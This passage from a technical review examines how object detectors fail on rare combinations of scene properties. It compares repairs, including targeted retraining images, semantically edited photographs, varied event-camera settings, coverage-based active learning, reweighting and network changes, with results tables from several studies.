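Most of the gain came from the first 20%, and the detector did no worse on ordinary scenes. The larger set from the first experiment already contained many overlapping cars, which may be why the new images prevented few misses there. These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the team reported the best recall among several stages of training.

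Both experiments used new test images, but these came from the same game as the training images, and the overlap images came from the same Scenic program. The results therefore do not show that the gain would carry over to real photographs. Overlap is a single scene property, so the experiments also did not test whether retraining can remove an interaction between properties.

The team had investigated a single misclassified image, in which a detector classified one car as three, and found that the car's closeness to the camera mattered. They then replaced 10% of the 4,000 training images in three different ways and tested each resulting detector on ordinary scenes.

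| Replacement images | Precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 7.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 7.9% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 8.4% |
| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 7.9% |

Retraining on altered copies of the failed image made the detector worse. Retraining on varied images of close cars reduced false detections, but the miss rate rose by about a point. Restricting the angle as well, to match the failed image more closely, gave a smaller gain in precision. Retraining images may therefore need to cover a broader range of scenes than the failure that prompted the retraining.

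### Edited objects in real photographs

*Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) presents a method that starts from real photographs. A network separates an object's shape from its appearance, then redraws the object with the same shape and a new appearance. An optimiser adjusts the new appearance to make the detector fail, but it can only blend the appearances of real objects of the same class, so it can't add meaningless pixel noise.

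Editing one object per image lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 81.2 to 62.4 on images from its own training set. Some edited objects blended into the background, and YOLOv3 labeled a dog that had been turned white near some sheep as a "sheep". People agreed with the original label for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of real ones, so a few of the apparent failures may be due to wrong labels.

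To test retraining, Shetty and colleagues trained the last layers of YOLOv3 further on real and edited images and, as a control, did the same with real images alone. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for detectors trained on COCO. VOC is a different collection of photographs, and UnRel shows objects in unusual relationships and settings.

| Further training | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
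| Real images only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Edited images, one round | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
| Edited images, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment, no edited images | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and edited images | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

All the test images are real, and the detector improved slightly on ordinary scenes as well as unusual ones. These results are better evidence than MetaOD's gain, which was measured on 100 images. But AutoAugment, which applies general image changes that don't target the detector's failures, did almost as well as four rounds of edited images, and combining the two methods worked best.

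The gain over the control was 0.7 points on the BDD100K driving images and 0.4 on driving images from China. These gains appeared only when the optimiser's sole objective was to make the detector miss objects. When the objective also included causing wrong labels, the optimiser produced unrealistic objects and the gains almost disappeared. Shetty and colleagues report averages over whole test sets, so it is unclear whether retraining removed particular failures, such as missing objects that match their background.

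### Training on varied sensor settings

Saha, Schuster and Stricker (2026), in *Sensor Generalization for Adaptive Sensing in Event-based Object Detection*, tested a truly unseen combination of camera settings, rather than of scene properties. An event camera records brightness changes at individual pixels instead of full pictures. Each pixel sends a signal when its brightness changes by more than a threshold, then pauses briefly before it can send another. The team varied the thresholds, the pause and the field of view in a driving simulator.

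Two detectors, RVT and SSMS, were each trained once on the standard settings alone and once on those settings plus six variants, each of which changed one kind of setting to a low or high value. This set of seven configurations resembles the minimal training set in the theory of Uselis and colleagues. The test used simulated towns absent from training. In the unseen combination, the camera had low thresholds, a long pause and a narrow field of view.

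| Detector and test settings | Average precision, standard training | Average precision, varied training |
|---|---|---|
| RVT, standard | 45.6 | 44.1 |
| RVT, unseen combination | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| SSMS, standard | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| SSMS, unseen combination | 40.7 | 48.1 |

Training on varied data raised average precision on the unseen combination by 6.1 points for RVT and 7.5 for SSMS. On the standard settings, it lowered RVT's average precision by 1.5 points and raised SSMS's by 1.5, so its effect there depended on the architecture.

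Saha and colleagues list a second configuration as a new combination of values seen in training, but no training configuration used its 25-millisecond pause. The pause had little effect in any test, so this hardly affects the result.

Their figures also show no harmful interaction between the three changes. Adding the changes' separate effects predicts scores for the unseen combination that are 2.6 to 4.6 points lower than the observed ones, for both detectors and both kinds of training. The narrow field of view caused nearly all of the loss, so varied training helped the detectors handle a single difficult setting better. The varied training set also contained seven recordings of the routes instead of one, so a fair control would need seven recordings with standard settings. The researchers did not test the detectors on a real event camera.

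### Choosing new images by coverage

When labelling is expensive, a developer needs to know which new images to label first. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing them, usually by picking items about which the current model is uncertain. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, also use missing combinations. They give each unlabelled item a score called coverage density:

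coverage density = Σ (number of missing *t*-way combinations in the item) / *t*, for *t* from 1 to 6

In the earlier example with four training images, the test image "night, dark, far" contains three pairs and one triple that were missing from training, so its coverage density is 3/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The image "day, bright, near" contains no combinations missing from training, so it scores 0.

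Katragadda and colleagues tested the method on six tabular datasets, with no images or neural networks. For the random forest used to choose the data, selecting by coverage density alone usually did worse than selecting at random. Multiplying coverage density by the model's uncertainty worked much better and came close to the best existing method.

They then used the selected data to train two other types of model. In the eight cases where the new model was at least 5% better than the original, the combined method always beat random selection, though by less than 2% in seven of them. Data chosen partly by coverage may therefore still be useful when a developer changes architecture. The earlier experiments with rotated digits are a reason for caution, because Cody and colleagues gained nothing by continuing to train on uncovered images alone.

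The method is harder to apply to photographs because a person or a model has to recognise a property, such as a dark coat, before a program can count it. In a table, an item's properties are known before anyone labels it. The coverage score also treats a combination as covered after one example, so it needs a minimum count, as ordinary coverage does.

### Choosing a repair

In the invented table, network A misses 40% of pedestrians with the bad combination. Training it on new images reduces this to 12%, while switching to network B without new images reduces it only to 25%. The developer should therefore collect images first. Changing the network afterwards might lower the miss rate by another 2 percentage points, which may not be worthwhile.

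New images are most useful when the training data has few or no examples of the combination. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) reports that pretrained YOLOv11 detectors tended to gain from low to moderate amounts of synthetic data, while very large amounts could be useless or harmful. Its best result on Cityscapes pedestrians raised mAP from 64.3 to 65.2.

Reweighting costs less because it uses images the developer already has. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show the combination. Each would have to appear about 53 times as often as any other image for the ten to make up 5% of the images used in training, and the network could memorise those ten pedestrians. A set of a million images with the same proportion would contain 1,000 examples, which would make reweighting much more promising. Reweighting cannot help with a combination that has no examples. Its benefit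 also depends on the network. For example, extra weight on objects near the border helped GFocal much more than a DETR-like detector.

Changing the network makes most sense when a fixed step causes the misses, as when NMS deletes the box of a person in a crowd. The developer can identify this cause without retraining by checking whether a correct, high-scoring box exists before NMS but not after it. For small objects, a larger input image may be enough, though increasing it from 512 to 768 pixels lengthened processing in Du and colleagues' Cascade R-CNN from 35 to 43 milliseconds per image.

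A newer architecture is less certain to fix the problem. *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark of detectors on unfamiliar kinds of images, found that improving the parts that combine features and predict boxes made detectors only marginally more robust, but that more pretraining data did improve robustness.

Any of these repairs can create new failures. Replacing common images with rare ones can reduce accuracy on familiar combinations, as Madan and colleagues found, and a new network may perform poorly on other combinations. The developer therefore needs to rerun the whole covering array as well as the scenes that failed, with new images and several training seeds.
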